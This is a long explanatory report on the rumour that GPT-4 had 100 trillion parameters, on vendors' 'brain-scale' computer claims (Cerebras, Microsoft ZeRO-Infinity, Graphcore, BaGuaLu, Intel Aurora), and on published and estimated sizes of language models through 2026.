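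The first denial was also hard to cite, because Altman had asked for the LessWrong notes to be taken down, which removed the best evidence against the rumour. In the thread that daveshapautomator started, one user remembered Altman saying that the next model would have the same number of parameters, but could not find the link. Another user gave the address of the notes but said the site seemed to be having issues. The original poster then found a news report of Altman's remarks and concluded that there was "some conflicting information", and that Feldman might have been giving away a secret. Romero waited seven months before reporting the denial.

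Other publications continued to repeat the claim. *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, ended with the rumour of a "server-melting 100 trillion parameters" and did not mention Altman's denial. On 1 November 2022, a blogger reposted the opening of Romero's first article as *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters*. Romero had corrected the number months earlier, but the repost included no disclaimer.

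Altman also never said how many parameters GPT-4 did have, so readers had to choose between a precise number and a vague denial. The AI software vendor neuroflash treated the two as competing rumours, one that GPT-4 was not much bigger than GPT-3 and the other that it had 100 trillion parameters. It found it "hard to tell which rumor is true" and guessed from the trend that the total would be above a trillion. That guess was closer to the later evidence than either rumour.

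The Hindu misreported Altman's denial. In January 2023, it said he had debunked a graphic about the amount of data used to train GPT-4, but the numbers in the graphic were parameter counts. Its readers could still have believed that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters.

The number also seemed plausible. Readers could have found a forecast of nearly the same size from Huang, who had arrived at it in a different way, for 2023, the year people expected GPT-4. Romero points out that once ChatGPT was famous, anyone who posted a dramatic chart about its successor could expect a large audience.

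### How large was GPT-4?

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company did not disclose, as The Decoder notes. The public evidence consists of leaks, remarks by a supplier and inferences from the service's speed and price. (Researchers have also estimated GPT-4's size from its training compute.)

In March 2023, the news site Semafor reported that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters, citing eight anonymous people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters*. Eight sources are a lot for a leak, but readers cannot tell whether each knew the number directly. The Decoder also describes a later leak that put the total at about 1.76 trillion, in eight parts of 220 billion each.

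The most detailed account came from the research firm SemiAnalysis in July 2023. *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) describes a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters, based on "many sources" that it does not name. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) gives the leaked figures as about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, or 1.78 trillion in all. That total nearly matches the one from the leak with eight parts, but the two accounts differ on how the model is built. They may describe the same network in different ways, or at least one of them may be wrong.

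Patel and Wong also make an argument that readers can check without trusting their sources. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory for each new token. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. Patel and Wong put fast human reading at about 33 tokens per second, and serving one user at that speed requires reading 67 terabytes per second. Eight H100s, Nvidia's best chips at the time, can together read about 27 terabytes per second. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on the older A100, for as little as $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. A model of that size must therefore have been sparse.

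This makes a dense GPT-4 with a trillion parameters very unlikely, and a dense one with 100 trillion far more unlikely. It does not show that GPT-4 had a trillion parameters, because a much smaller dense model would also have been fast enough. Patel and Wong still depend on their anonymous sources for the total parameter count.

The leaked design may also explain Altman's statement that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3. The statement was wrong if he meant total parameters, since 1.8 trillion is about ten times GPT-3's size. But if the router sent each token to two of the 16 experts, a common choice in such models, about 220 billion expert parameters would be active at a time, only a quarter more than GPT-3 uses. Altman may have been thinking of active parameters, or OpenAI may have settled on a larger model after the meetup.

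In March 2024 Nvidia appeared to confirm that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters. In his keynote that month, Huang showed a model labelled "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, according to Windows Report. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) paraphrases him as saying that GPT-4 itself is about that size. Jim Fan, a research manager at Nvidia, wrote on X that "GPT-4-1.8T" could finish training in 90 days on 2,000 of the company's new Blackwell chips.

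Nvidia was in a good position to know GPT-4's size, because OpenAI trained its models on Nvidia's chips. But the 1.8 trillion figure had been public for eight months, and Huang and Fan could have used it as a convenient example without checking it with OpenAI. Windows Report adds that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the number. The keynote makes the SemiAnalysis account more credible, since Nvidia would probably have avoided a figure it knew to be badly wrong, but the keynote may not be an independent source.

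A later estimate by the research group Epoch AI depends even more on the earlier figures. Epoch AI used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in 2024, was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. Multiplying that by eight gives 1.6 trillion for GPT-4, but this cannot confirm GPT-4's size because Epoch AI had assumed a size for GPT-4 to calculate GPT-4o's.

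The best-supported range is therefore 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion total parameters, and the upper end is more likely because the more detailed leaks agree on it. Feldman's figure for GPT-4 was 56 to 100 times too high. Huang's 2021 forecast exceeded the largest model on his 2024 slide by a similar factor.

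## What did the makers of "brain-scale" computers show?

When Feldman told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, he was announcing a computer that Cerebras said could handle 120 trillion. Between 2021 and 2023, Microsoft, the chip maker Graphcore, a team of Chinese researchers and Intel also said that their systems could "support", "handle" or "train" models of between one trillion and 500 trillion parameters.

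Those verbs describe very different achievements. A machine can store a model if it has enough memory. It passes a capacity test if it also runs some training steps, updating the parameters without making the model useful. A developer who has trained the model has a set of parameters that predicts text well and that other people can test.

### What storing and training require

A finished model usually takes up two bytes per parameter, but training needs several times as much memory. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), who work at Intel, count at least 16 bytes per parameter for a common training method:

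- 2 bytes for the parameter itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the error
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the parameter, so that rounding does not wipe out small adjustments
- 8 bytes for running averages of past gradients, which help to set the size of each adjustment

A 100-trillion-parameter model would therefore need at least 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) of memory. That would fill the memory of 20,000 A100 chips, Nvidia's best in 2021, leaving no room for the intermediate results of the calculation.

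Time is a separate requirement. Suppose a dense model of this size processes 4 million tokens in each training step, on a machine that sustains one exaFLOP (10^18 FLOP) per second:

- One step: 6 × 10^14 × (4 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 40 minutes
- GPT-3's 300 billion tokens: 75,000 steps, or 5.7 years

A team could finish a capacity test of several steps in an afternoon on a machine that would need years to complete the full training run.

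### ZeRO-Infinity: 32 trillion parameters on 512 chips

Microsoft published the best-documented capacity test in April 2021, the month of Huang's forecast. Its engineers worried about a "memory wall" because chip memory was growing far more slowly than models. According to *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), the memory of a single GPU (the type of chip most developers use for training) had grown only fivefold in three years, from 16 to 80 gigabytes. Just fitting a trillion-parameter model in memory for training took 800 of Nvidia's V100 chips.

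ZeRO-Infinity is software that gets around this limit in two ways. It divides the parameters, gradients and running averages among all the chips, so that no chip keeps a full copy. It also moves whatever the chips don't currently need to the servers' ordinary memory and solid-state drives. Microsoft's *ZeRO-Infinity and DeepSpeed* describes a server with over 50 times as much drive storage as GPU memory. The drives transfer only 10 to 25 gigabytes per second, compared with about 900 for the GPU's own memory, so the software moves data while the chips are calculating.

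In Microsoft's measured runs, 32 servers with a total of 512 V100 GPUs held and updated a model with 32 trillion parameters. Microsoft marked its figures for 64 and 128 servers as projections, including its estimate that about a hundred servers could train a model with more than 100 trillion parameters. That estimate is plausible because it extends the measured ratio of one trillion parameters per server.

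The system reached about 25 petaFLOP per second on 512 chips. At that speed, training a dense 32-trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would take 73 years. Training a 100-trillion-parameter model on a hundred servers would take about as long, because the speed and the amount of arithmetic would both roughly triple.

Microsoft wrote that researchers could scale up to hundreds of trillions of parameters "as the compute becomes available", and the paper's conclusion says that models of this size would need much more computing power. The software had a more immediate use in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular task. Fine-tuning needs far less arithmetic than training from scratch but nearly as much memory per parameter. Microsoft said a researcher with a single GPU could now fine-tune a model larger than GPT-3.

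### Cerebras: 120 trillion parameters on one machine

Cerebras approached the same problem with hardware. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one. Its CS-2, a machine the size of a small refrigerator, contains a chip with 850,000 processing cores and 40 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that memory is enough to train a model of only 2.5 billion parameters.

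The design that Cerebras announced in August 2021 takes the parameters off the chip. Trader (2021), in *Wafer Scale to 'Brain-Scale'*, explains that the weights normally stay on the wafer while the data passes through. In the new arrangement, which Cerebras calls weight streaming, the data stays and the weights move:

1. A separate memory unit, MemoryX, stores all the weights in a mixture of ordinary memory and flash storage.
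2. MemoryX sends the weights of one layer to the wafer, which applies them to a batch of data and keeps the results. The next layer's weights follow.
3. After the last layer, the wafer works backwards through the network, calculates the gradients and sends them to MemoryX.
4. Processors inside MemoryX use the gradients to update the weights.

The wafer needs room for only one layer's calculations at a time, so the size of MemoryX limits the size of the whole model. Cerebras offered MemoryX in sizes from 4 terabytes, for 200 billion parameters, to 2.4 petabytes, for 120 trillion. Both work out to exactly 20 bytes per parameter, so the famous 120 trillion figure was the largest memory on offer divided by 20 bytes. The figure was sound as a claim about storage, because Intel's engineers put the minimum for training at less than 20 bytes per parameter.

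The company went further in the headline of its announcement, promising "Training of 120 Trillion Parameters on Single CS-2". Feldman was more candid in Wired's *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*. "We built it with synthetic parameters," he said, adding that Cerebras had not trained a model and that none of that size existed yet. He presumably meant that engineers had filled the memory with generated numbers to check that the system could move and process them. Cerebras had published no benchmark results, and Mike Demler, a chip analyst, told Wired that the machine's speed, efficiency and cost were still unclear.

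The company's progress with real models was modest. Feldman told Trader that layers of GPT-3 were running on the CS-2. Cerebras had announced SwarmX, a network that would join up to 192 machines, each applying the same weights to different data. Feldman thought clusters of 16 and 32 machines were a realistic near-term goal. The company's chart of performance at 192 machines was a projection.

His own figures also imply that one machine would take far too long to train a brain-scale model. He said a trillion-parameter Microsoft model, MSFT-1T, had taken 25,000 to 30,000 petaFLOP-days to train. (One petaFLOP-day is the work a machine does in a day at one petaFLOP per second.) A dense model with 120 trillion parameters needs 120 times as much computation to train on the same text, or at least 3 million petaFLOP-days. If a CS-2 could sustain 10 petaFLOP per second, a single machine would take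 more than 800 years, and the full cluster of 192 would take more than four years.

Probably no one ever trained MSFT-1T. In a 2020 post about DeepSpeed, its training software, Microsoft said that training a trillion-parameter model was "no longer a far-fetched dream". In April 2021 the company still put the largest trained dense model at just over a hundred billion parameters. Feldman seems to have counted a model that Microsoft said it could train as one that it had trained.

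In 2024 Cerebras advertised a limit of 24 trillion parameters for the CS-2's successor, the CS-3, one fifth of its earlier figure of 120 trillion. The models customers have trained on its hardware are much smaller. Cerebras describes Jais 2, an Arabic model built with research groups in the United Arab Emirates, as the first frontier language model both trained and deployed on its systems. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, about 1,700 times fewer than 120 trillion.

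Cerebras nevertheless raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $23 billion. Oracle will become its next big cloud customer after OpenAI and Amazon, according to *Oracle will offer Cerebras AI computers in its cloud from 2027* (Dina, 2026).

### Graphcore's Good computer

Graphcore, a British chip company, announced the largest number of all in March 2022. Its founders, Toon and Knowles (2022), in *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, promised a machine that would "surpass the parametric capacity of the brain", which they put at more than 100 trillion parameters. They named it the Good computer after Jack Good, a British mathematician who had written about ultra-intelligent machines in 1965. Graphcore planned to deliver it by 2024 with these specifications:

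- models of up to 500 trillion parameters
- more than 10 exaFLOP per second
- up to 4 petabytes of memory
- a price of about $120 million, depending on the configuration

Graphcore had planned this machine but not built it, so it had no capacity test to report. But the specifications are detailed enough to check against one another.

Four petabytes of memory for 500 trillion parameters is 8 bytes per parameter. That is more than enough to store a finished model, but only half the 16 bytes that Intel's engineers consider the minimum for training. With the Intel method, the Good computer could have trained at most 250 trillion parameters within its own memory. Graphcore might have trained all 500 trillion by using less precise numbers, a training method that keeps fewer running averages, or external drives like those ZeRO-Infinity uses. Toon and Knowles did not say how they intended to do it.

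The speed was a bigger problem. At a full 10 exaFLOP per second, a dense model with 500 trillion parameters would take:

- 2.9 years to train on 300 billion tokens
- about 95,000 years at 20 tokens per parameter, the later rule of thumb for making the best use of a computing budget

No machine runs at full speed throughout training. At 35% of full speed, which is good for a large cluster, the times become 8 years and about 270,000 years.

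In 90 days at full speed, the Good computer could have performed 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the 20-token rule, that is the right amount to train a dense model with about 800 billion parameters, roughly 1/600 the size of the model in the announcement.

The plan looks more reasonable with a sparse model. If each token used only 1% of the 500 trillion parameters, training on 300 billion tokens would take about ten days. Graphcore did not specify a sparse model, but its announcement credited Good with foreseeing machines with "highly parallel sparse connections", so the company's designers may have had one in mind.

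Graphcore ran short of money before it finished the machine. It took in $2.7 million in 2022 and lost $205 million, according to Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics-chip industry. A single Good computer would have sold for about 44 times that year's revenue. In October 2023 Graphcore warned that it needed new funds by May 2024 to keep operating, The Next Web (2024) reports. The Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in July 2024 for an estimated $500 million to $600 million. Sources told Jon Peddie Research at the time that the Good computer was "far from ready", so Graphcore very likely missed its 2024 date.

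Graphcore still operates as a SoftBank subsidiary. Turing Post reports that SoftBank invested another $457 million in it in 2026. Toon stepped down as executive chair on 31 July that year.

### BaGuaLu: from capability to "trained" model

In April 2022, a month after Graphcore's announcement, Chinese researchers from Tsinghua University, the technology company Alibaba and other institutions presented BaGuaLu, a system for training sparse models on the new Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi. The system used all 96,000 of the machine's nodes, each with 390 cores, for a total of about 37 million cores.

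The summary of *BAGUALU* (Ma, He and Qiu, 2022) states that the system "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than one exaFLOP per second. The wording changes for models with 174 trillion parameters, which the system "has the capability to train", a number that "rivals the number of synapses in a human brain". The Decoder reported that the team had trained a smaller model, with 1.93 trillion parameters, and that the system would make larger ones possible.

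The summary gives a speed for the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, which a team can measure in a few training steps. It gives no speed for the 174-trillion-parameter model and no measure of accuracy for either. On this evidence, the team tested the machine's capacity at 14.5 trillion parameters and only claimed capacity at 174 trillion. Fully training the 14.5-trillion-parameter model was conceivable. Even if the model had been dense, training it on 300 billion tokens would have taken about ten months at one exaFLOP per second, and a sparse model needs less time. But few supercomputer centres would give one project the entire machine for so long.

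Most reports lost the distinction. In June 2022 the South China Morning Post wrote that the team had used the Sunway machine "to train" a model with 174 trillion parameters (SCMP's *China supercomputer achieves global first with 'brain-scale' AI model* (2022)). It listed possible uses in self-driving cars and facial recognition, as if a working model already existed. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* took its account from the newspaper and repeated the claim. The Next Platform, a trade site, was more careful. Its *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* described a model running at 14.5 trillion parameters and a system able to scale to 174 trillion.

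The error also reached the research literature. In *Dive into Big Model Training* (July 2022), Liu and Jiang included BaGuaLu in a table of large models "released in recent years", with 174 trillion parameters and a date of April 2021, a year too early. Just below the table, they note the same problem with Microsoft's ZeRO, explaining that an earlier version could fit a trillion parameters only in theory and that its developers had actually trained a model with 17 billion.

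The researchers were partly responsible for the confusion. The English abstract of a Tsinghua article on the project, *高效训练百万亿参数预训练模型的系统挑战和对策* (roughly, "System challenges and solutions for efficiently training pre-trained models with a hundred trillion parameters"), refers to a "pre-trained model with 174 trillion parameters". In this field, "pre-trained" is also a general name for a type of model, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that the model had already been trained.

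Tsinghua researchers have since returned to much smaller models. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports running a sparse model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, at more than 2 exaFLOP per second. That is twice the original system's speed, with a parameter count 167 times smaller than the original's headline figure.

Their work also shows that a short capacity test can miss problems that crash longer runs. In a sparse model, the router sometimes sends far more tokens than usual to a few experts, and the chips that hold those experts may run out of memory. Zhai and colleagues found marked imbalances in about 2.9% of training steps, with loads of up to 2.6 times the average. In a test with a 423-billion-parameter model, steps like these could crash the run, and each restart took as long as 16 normal steps. If the imbalances occur at random, a ten-step test has about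 a 75% chance of avoiding them all, but they will occur repeatedly in a run of many thousands of steps.

### Aurora's trillion-parameter model

Intel made a smaller claim in 2023, when it announced Aurora genAI, a model for scientists with up to a trillion parameters (Mujtaba, 2023, *Intel Announces Aurora genAI, Generative AI Model With 1 Trillion Parameters*). The model would run on Aurora, a new supercomputer that Intel had helped build for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

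That November, Intel (2023) said that Aurora could "efficiently handle" trillion-parameter models with 64 of its more than 10,000 nodes. Argonne had run four copies of such a model side by side on 256 nodes. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* said in its headline that training had just begun, but the article described tests on 64 nodes.

Intel's figure is easy to believe as a claim about memory. Each node has 12 processing units with 64 gigabytes each, so 64 nodes have 49 terabytes, three times the minimum for training a trillion parameters. Slides by Foster (2024) give a rate of 180 teraFLOP per second for each unit and assume that language models would achieve 40% of it. At that speed, the 64 nodes would need about a year to train a dense trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens. The whole machine would need a little over two days, or five months at 20 tokens per parameter. This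 plan was therefore feasible on its computer, unlike the plans for 100 trillion parameters.

The slides list planned models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion, 13 billion, 70 billion, 200 billion and one trillion parameters. In 2026, Vooturi and colleagues described a series of models that Intel had trained on Aurora. The largest is a sparse model with 220 billion parameters, well short of a trillion, and only 10 billion of them are active.

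It was also closer to a capacity test than to a finished model. Vooturi and colleagues stopped after 100 billion tokens because they mainly wanted to show that their software worked at that size. By the rule of six, the run took 6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2% of GPT-3's training compute. A smaller model in the same series, with 7 billion parameters and 1.3 billion active, used five times as much compute because it was trained on 4 trillion tokens.

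Vooturi and colleagues give benchmark scores for that smaller model but not for the largest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller model began to score better than random guessing only at around a trillion tokens, ten times as many as the largest model received. Larger models often learn more from each token, so the 220-billion-parameter model may have learned more than the smaller one had at the same point in training. Its training still used far fewer than the "trillions of tokens" that Intel had described in 2023.

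Intel's own runs were much smaller than the plan it had publicized. Argonne may have trained other models for its science project that Intel's engineers do not cover, so their results do not rule out a larger Aurora model.

### Was memory the main obstacle?

The vendors had a reasonable case, because their designs were useful at sizes far below 100 trillion parameters. In 2021, a researcher training a model of even a few billion parameters had to split it across several chips, which often meant rewriting much of the program. Vooturi and colleagues note that training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 112 gigabytes of memory, too much for one of Aurora's 64-gigabyte units. Cerebras and Microsoft both offered ways to avoid much of the splitting and rewriting.

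"Support" was also a fair word for what most of the makers offered, because a company that sells memory can state how large a model will fit without promising to train one. Feldman made this argument himself when he told Wired, "we're infrastructure builders".

This defence works better for the technical descriptions than for the publicity. Cerebras put "Training" in its headline, and its announcement quoted Rick Stevens, a senior scientist at Argonne, saying that with language models "the more parameters, the better the results". A customer could easily have concluded that the industry needed only more memory to build a useful brain-scale model. The chip analyst Linley Gwennap praised the Cerebras design, but he told Trader that the main obstacle to using very large models was the time needed to train them.

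Aurora provides a rough test of this. According to Foster's slides, it has 8 petabytes of fast memory attached to its GPUs, twice what Graphcore planned for the Good computer. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough to hold 500 trillion parameters during training. Based on the same slides, its combined speed is about 23 exaFLOP per second, also around twice Graphcore's target. Aurora is therefore a brain-scale computer by the vendors' measure, but the largest model that Vooturi and colleagues trained on it would fill less than 1/2,000 of that GPU memory.

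## How large did models become?

Other developers also trained models far smaller than the biggest machines could hold. By December 2026, the largest model with downloadable parameters and a stated size was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, about one thirty-sixth of 100 trillion. Because it is sparse, it uses only about 104 billion parameters on each token, fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020.

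In the table below, "published" means the developer gave the figure in a paper, a model page or an announcement. "Leaked" figures come from anonymous sources. Outsiders inferred the "estimated" figures from a model's price, speed or knowledge.

| Date | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 175 billion | Published |
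| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | 530 billion | 530 billion | Published |
| April 2022 | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 540 billion | Published |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1–1.8 trillion | Perhaps 220 billion or more | Leaked |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About 200 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | About 400 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
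| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 405 billion | Published |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Published |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 3 trillion | Unknown | Stated by Elon Musk |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Published |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | About 9.7 trillion (range 3.2–28.7) | Unknown | Estimated |
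| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | Published |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Published |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Published |

### Dense models stopped growing in 2022

PaLM came 22 months after GPT-3 and is about three times its size, which works out to a doubling roughly every 14 months. No developer appears to have described a larger trained dense language model since PaLM. Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI counted among the largest frontier models at the end of 2024, is only three quarters of PaLM's size.

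Engineers could have trained larger dense models. In 2021 Nvidia ran training steps of a dense trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 chips, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer from Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. The run was a capacity test, and there is no sign that anyone later trained a dense model of that size to a useful state.

Meanwhile, much smaller models were catching up on some tests. In 2022 the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, had 540 billion parameters, the same number as PaLM. By 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it, Scientific American reports. Over roughly the same period, the cost of that performance fell from about $20 to 7 cents per million tokens. This removed one reason to build a bigger PaLM, although 60% is a modest score and reaching it does not mean that a small model could match a large one at everything.

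### Open-weight models passed two trillion parameters in 2026

The growth since then has been in sparse models. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the largest in December 2024 was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2 raised the record to a trillion seven months later.

DeepSeek's next major version, V4, was probably larger than Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* says that the company's models were the largest open ones for nine of the twelve months before K3. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, nine months after K2 came out. *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 快科技, lists Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters and does not include V4. Together, these facts suggest that the largest version of V4 has between one and two trillion parameters.

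Kimi K3 then nearly tripled K2's size. Its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, or 1.8% of them, yet 3.7% of all its parameters are active, because every token also passes through attention layers and other shared parts. If the experts are all the same size, the shared parts hold about 55 billion parameters and each expert about 3 billion:

- Total: 55 billion + 896 × 3.04 billion ≈ 2.78 trillion
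- Active: 55 billion + 16 × 3.04 billion ≈ 104 billion

Moonshot had released K3's weights by 28 July, when 36氪 published *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026). The headline rounds the parameter count up to 3 trillion, as Moonshot does in calling K3 a "3T-class" model. 腾讯科技 calculates that one copy of the parameters takes up 5.56 terabytes, which would fill about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used for training, so outsiders cannot work out K3's training compute from its size.

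Alibaba's Qwen team followed on 13 August with Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, named for its 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. According to 腾讯科技's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, Alibaba had until then kept its largest model series, Max, closed. Qwen3.8 has 512 experts and sends each token to ten of them, plus one that every token uses. The design is close to K3's but has fewer, larger experts.

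The French company Mistral trained its trillion-parameter Large 4 model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). In 2021 Huang had expected a trillion-parameter model to occupy Selene for three to four months. The two runs are not equivalent, because Mistral's model needs only about a twentieth of the arithmetic per token that a dense model of the same size would. Mistral had released the weights by 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

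A newer version may already have broken Kimi K3's record. In November, 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper, described Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world but gave no parameter count. If the description is right, K3.1 Pro has at least as many parameters as K3.

DeepSeek may build even larger models. 快科技 relays a report by The Information, an American news site, that the company is training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans one with 8 trillion. The report is based on a leak that DeepSeek has not confirmed. The other specifications in 快科技's article are guesses it generated with an AI model. 快科技 expected the 2-trillion-parameter model to be called V4.1 Pro, but DeepSeek's list of releases, which runs to 13 November 2026, includes no model of that name.

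The largest open-weight model grew about fourfold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, doubling every nine months. At that pace, an open model would reach 100 trillion parameters in mid-2030. However, like Nvidia's slide, this calculation uses only record-setting models, and the last one accounts for much of the growth.

Over a longer period the growth looks much slower. According to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (2026), the consultancy Omdia found that frontier models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Published parameter counts broadly support this. The largest dense model has hardly grown since October 2021, and total parameters rose by about 11% a year from Google's Switch Transformer in January 2021 to Kimi K3. But neither comparison includes closed models, which may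 be several times larger.

### What do the closed laboratories disclose?

Moonshot concedes that K3 still trails the best closed models, naming Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose developers have not disclosed their sizes. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for any of its leading models since GPT-3, and Anthropic has never published one for Claude. Google disclosed the size of PaLM but not of its 2023 successor, PaLM 2, or of its large Gemini models.

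Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has been more open. At an investment conference in November 2025, he said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were built on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. This is better evidence than an anonymous leak because the head of a company can find out how large its models are. But Musk gave round numbers in conversation, without active parameter counts, and outsiders cannot download these models to check. His Grok 5 figure was for a planned model. If he was right about Grok 3, it was slightly larger than Kimi K3 and came out 17 months earlier.

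### Inferring size from price and speed

In December 2024, Epoch AI argued that the leading models were probably close to a tenth of GPT-4's size. If models had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the largest would by then have been about four times GPT-4's size.

Some of the evidence came from the best open-weight models at the time, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both are dense, and both did better than the original GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks, so a developer evidently no longer needed a trillion parameters to match it.

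For closed models, Epoch AI started from what customers could observe:

| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Inferred total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (assumed from leaks) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Up to 55 | $30 | Not estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion |
| GPT-4o | 100–150 | $10 | About 200 billion |

A larger model generally costs more to run and produces each token more slowly, because the chips have to read more parameters from memory. Epoch AI modelled how quickly and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips, at $3 an hour each, could serve GPT-4 and scaled-down copies of it, then allowed for OpenAI's markup over the cost of the chips. A copy about an eighth of GPT-4's size best matched GPT-4o's speed and price. Taking GPT-4's size as 1.8 trillion parameters, that copy would have about 200 billion.

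Epoch AI warned that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, giving a range of 100 billion to 400 billion parameters. It called its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a guess. Anthropic could perhaps have served a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, but only by breaking even, and Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic was making a profit.

The method also depends on how sparse a model is. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with scaled-down versions of GPT-4 that had the same proportion of active parameters. Speed depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so a sparser model could be just as fast with many more total parameters. Thirteen days after the analysis appeared, DeepSeek released V3, which uses only 5.5% of its parameters on each token. If OpenAI had made a similar change, GPT-4o could have many more than 200 billion parameters. The claim that each token now passed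 through fewer parameters is therefore more reliable than the estimates of total size.

Epoch AI attributed the shrinkage mainly to demand for chatbots. A company that spends heavily on answering users saves money by training a smaller model on more text. Developers had also learned to train small models on the output of large ones, and newer scaling laws favoured more data over more parameters. Models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which made fast, cheap tokens more valuable.

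Epoch AI did not expect models to keep shrinking. It gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation, due in the first half of 2025, would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold in three years. It thought a model with 100 trillion parameters could already be served at about $3,000 per million output tokens. That is 300 times the price of GPT-4o, and Epoch AI guessed that most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that spent longer reasoning.

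### Estimates for the models of 2026

Later evidence suggests that closed models started growing again. In April 2026, Bojie Li of the company Pine AI published a method for estimating a model's size from how many facts it can recall. According to Alan Thompson, an analyst who keeps a table of model sizes, Li tested 89 open-weight models of known size and fitted a line relating size to accuracy, with an R² of 0.917. He then used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models. GPT-5.5 answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to about 9.7 trillion parameters.

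The 90% range runs from 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion, a factor of three in either direction. Even that may be too narrow, because Li had to extrapolate well beyond his data to reach an estimate several times larger than the largest open-weight models of the time. Recall also depends on the training text, so a model trained on more text about obscure subjects would look larger than it is. Still, the whole range is above GPT-4's leaked size and below 100 trillion.

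A LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, also estimates that the models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, based on the memory and speed of the machines that serve them, the available training compute and scaling laws. It forecasts perhaps 240 trillion in 2028, which would require parameter counts to double about every five months, much faster than open-weight models have grown since 2024.

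GPT-6 is also rumoured to have ten trillion parameters. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* ("A 10-trillion-parameter model is bound to end up in a cage") repeated the rumour in August 2026. The article does not strengthen the other estimates, because it attributes Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI and lists Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters, although Alibaba's own figure is 2.4 trillion.

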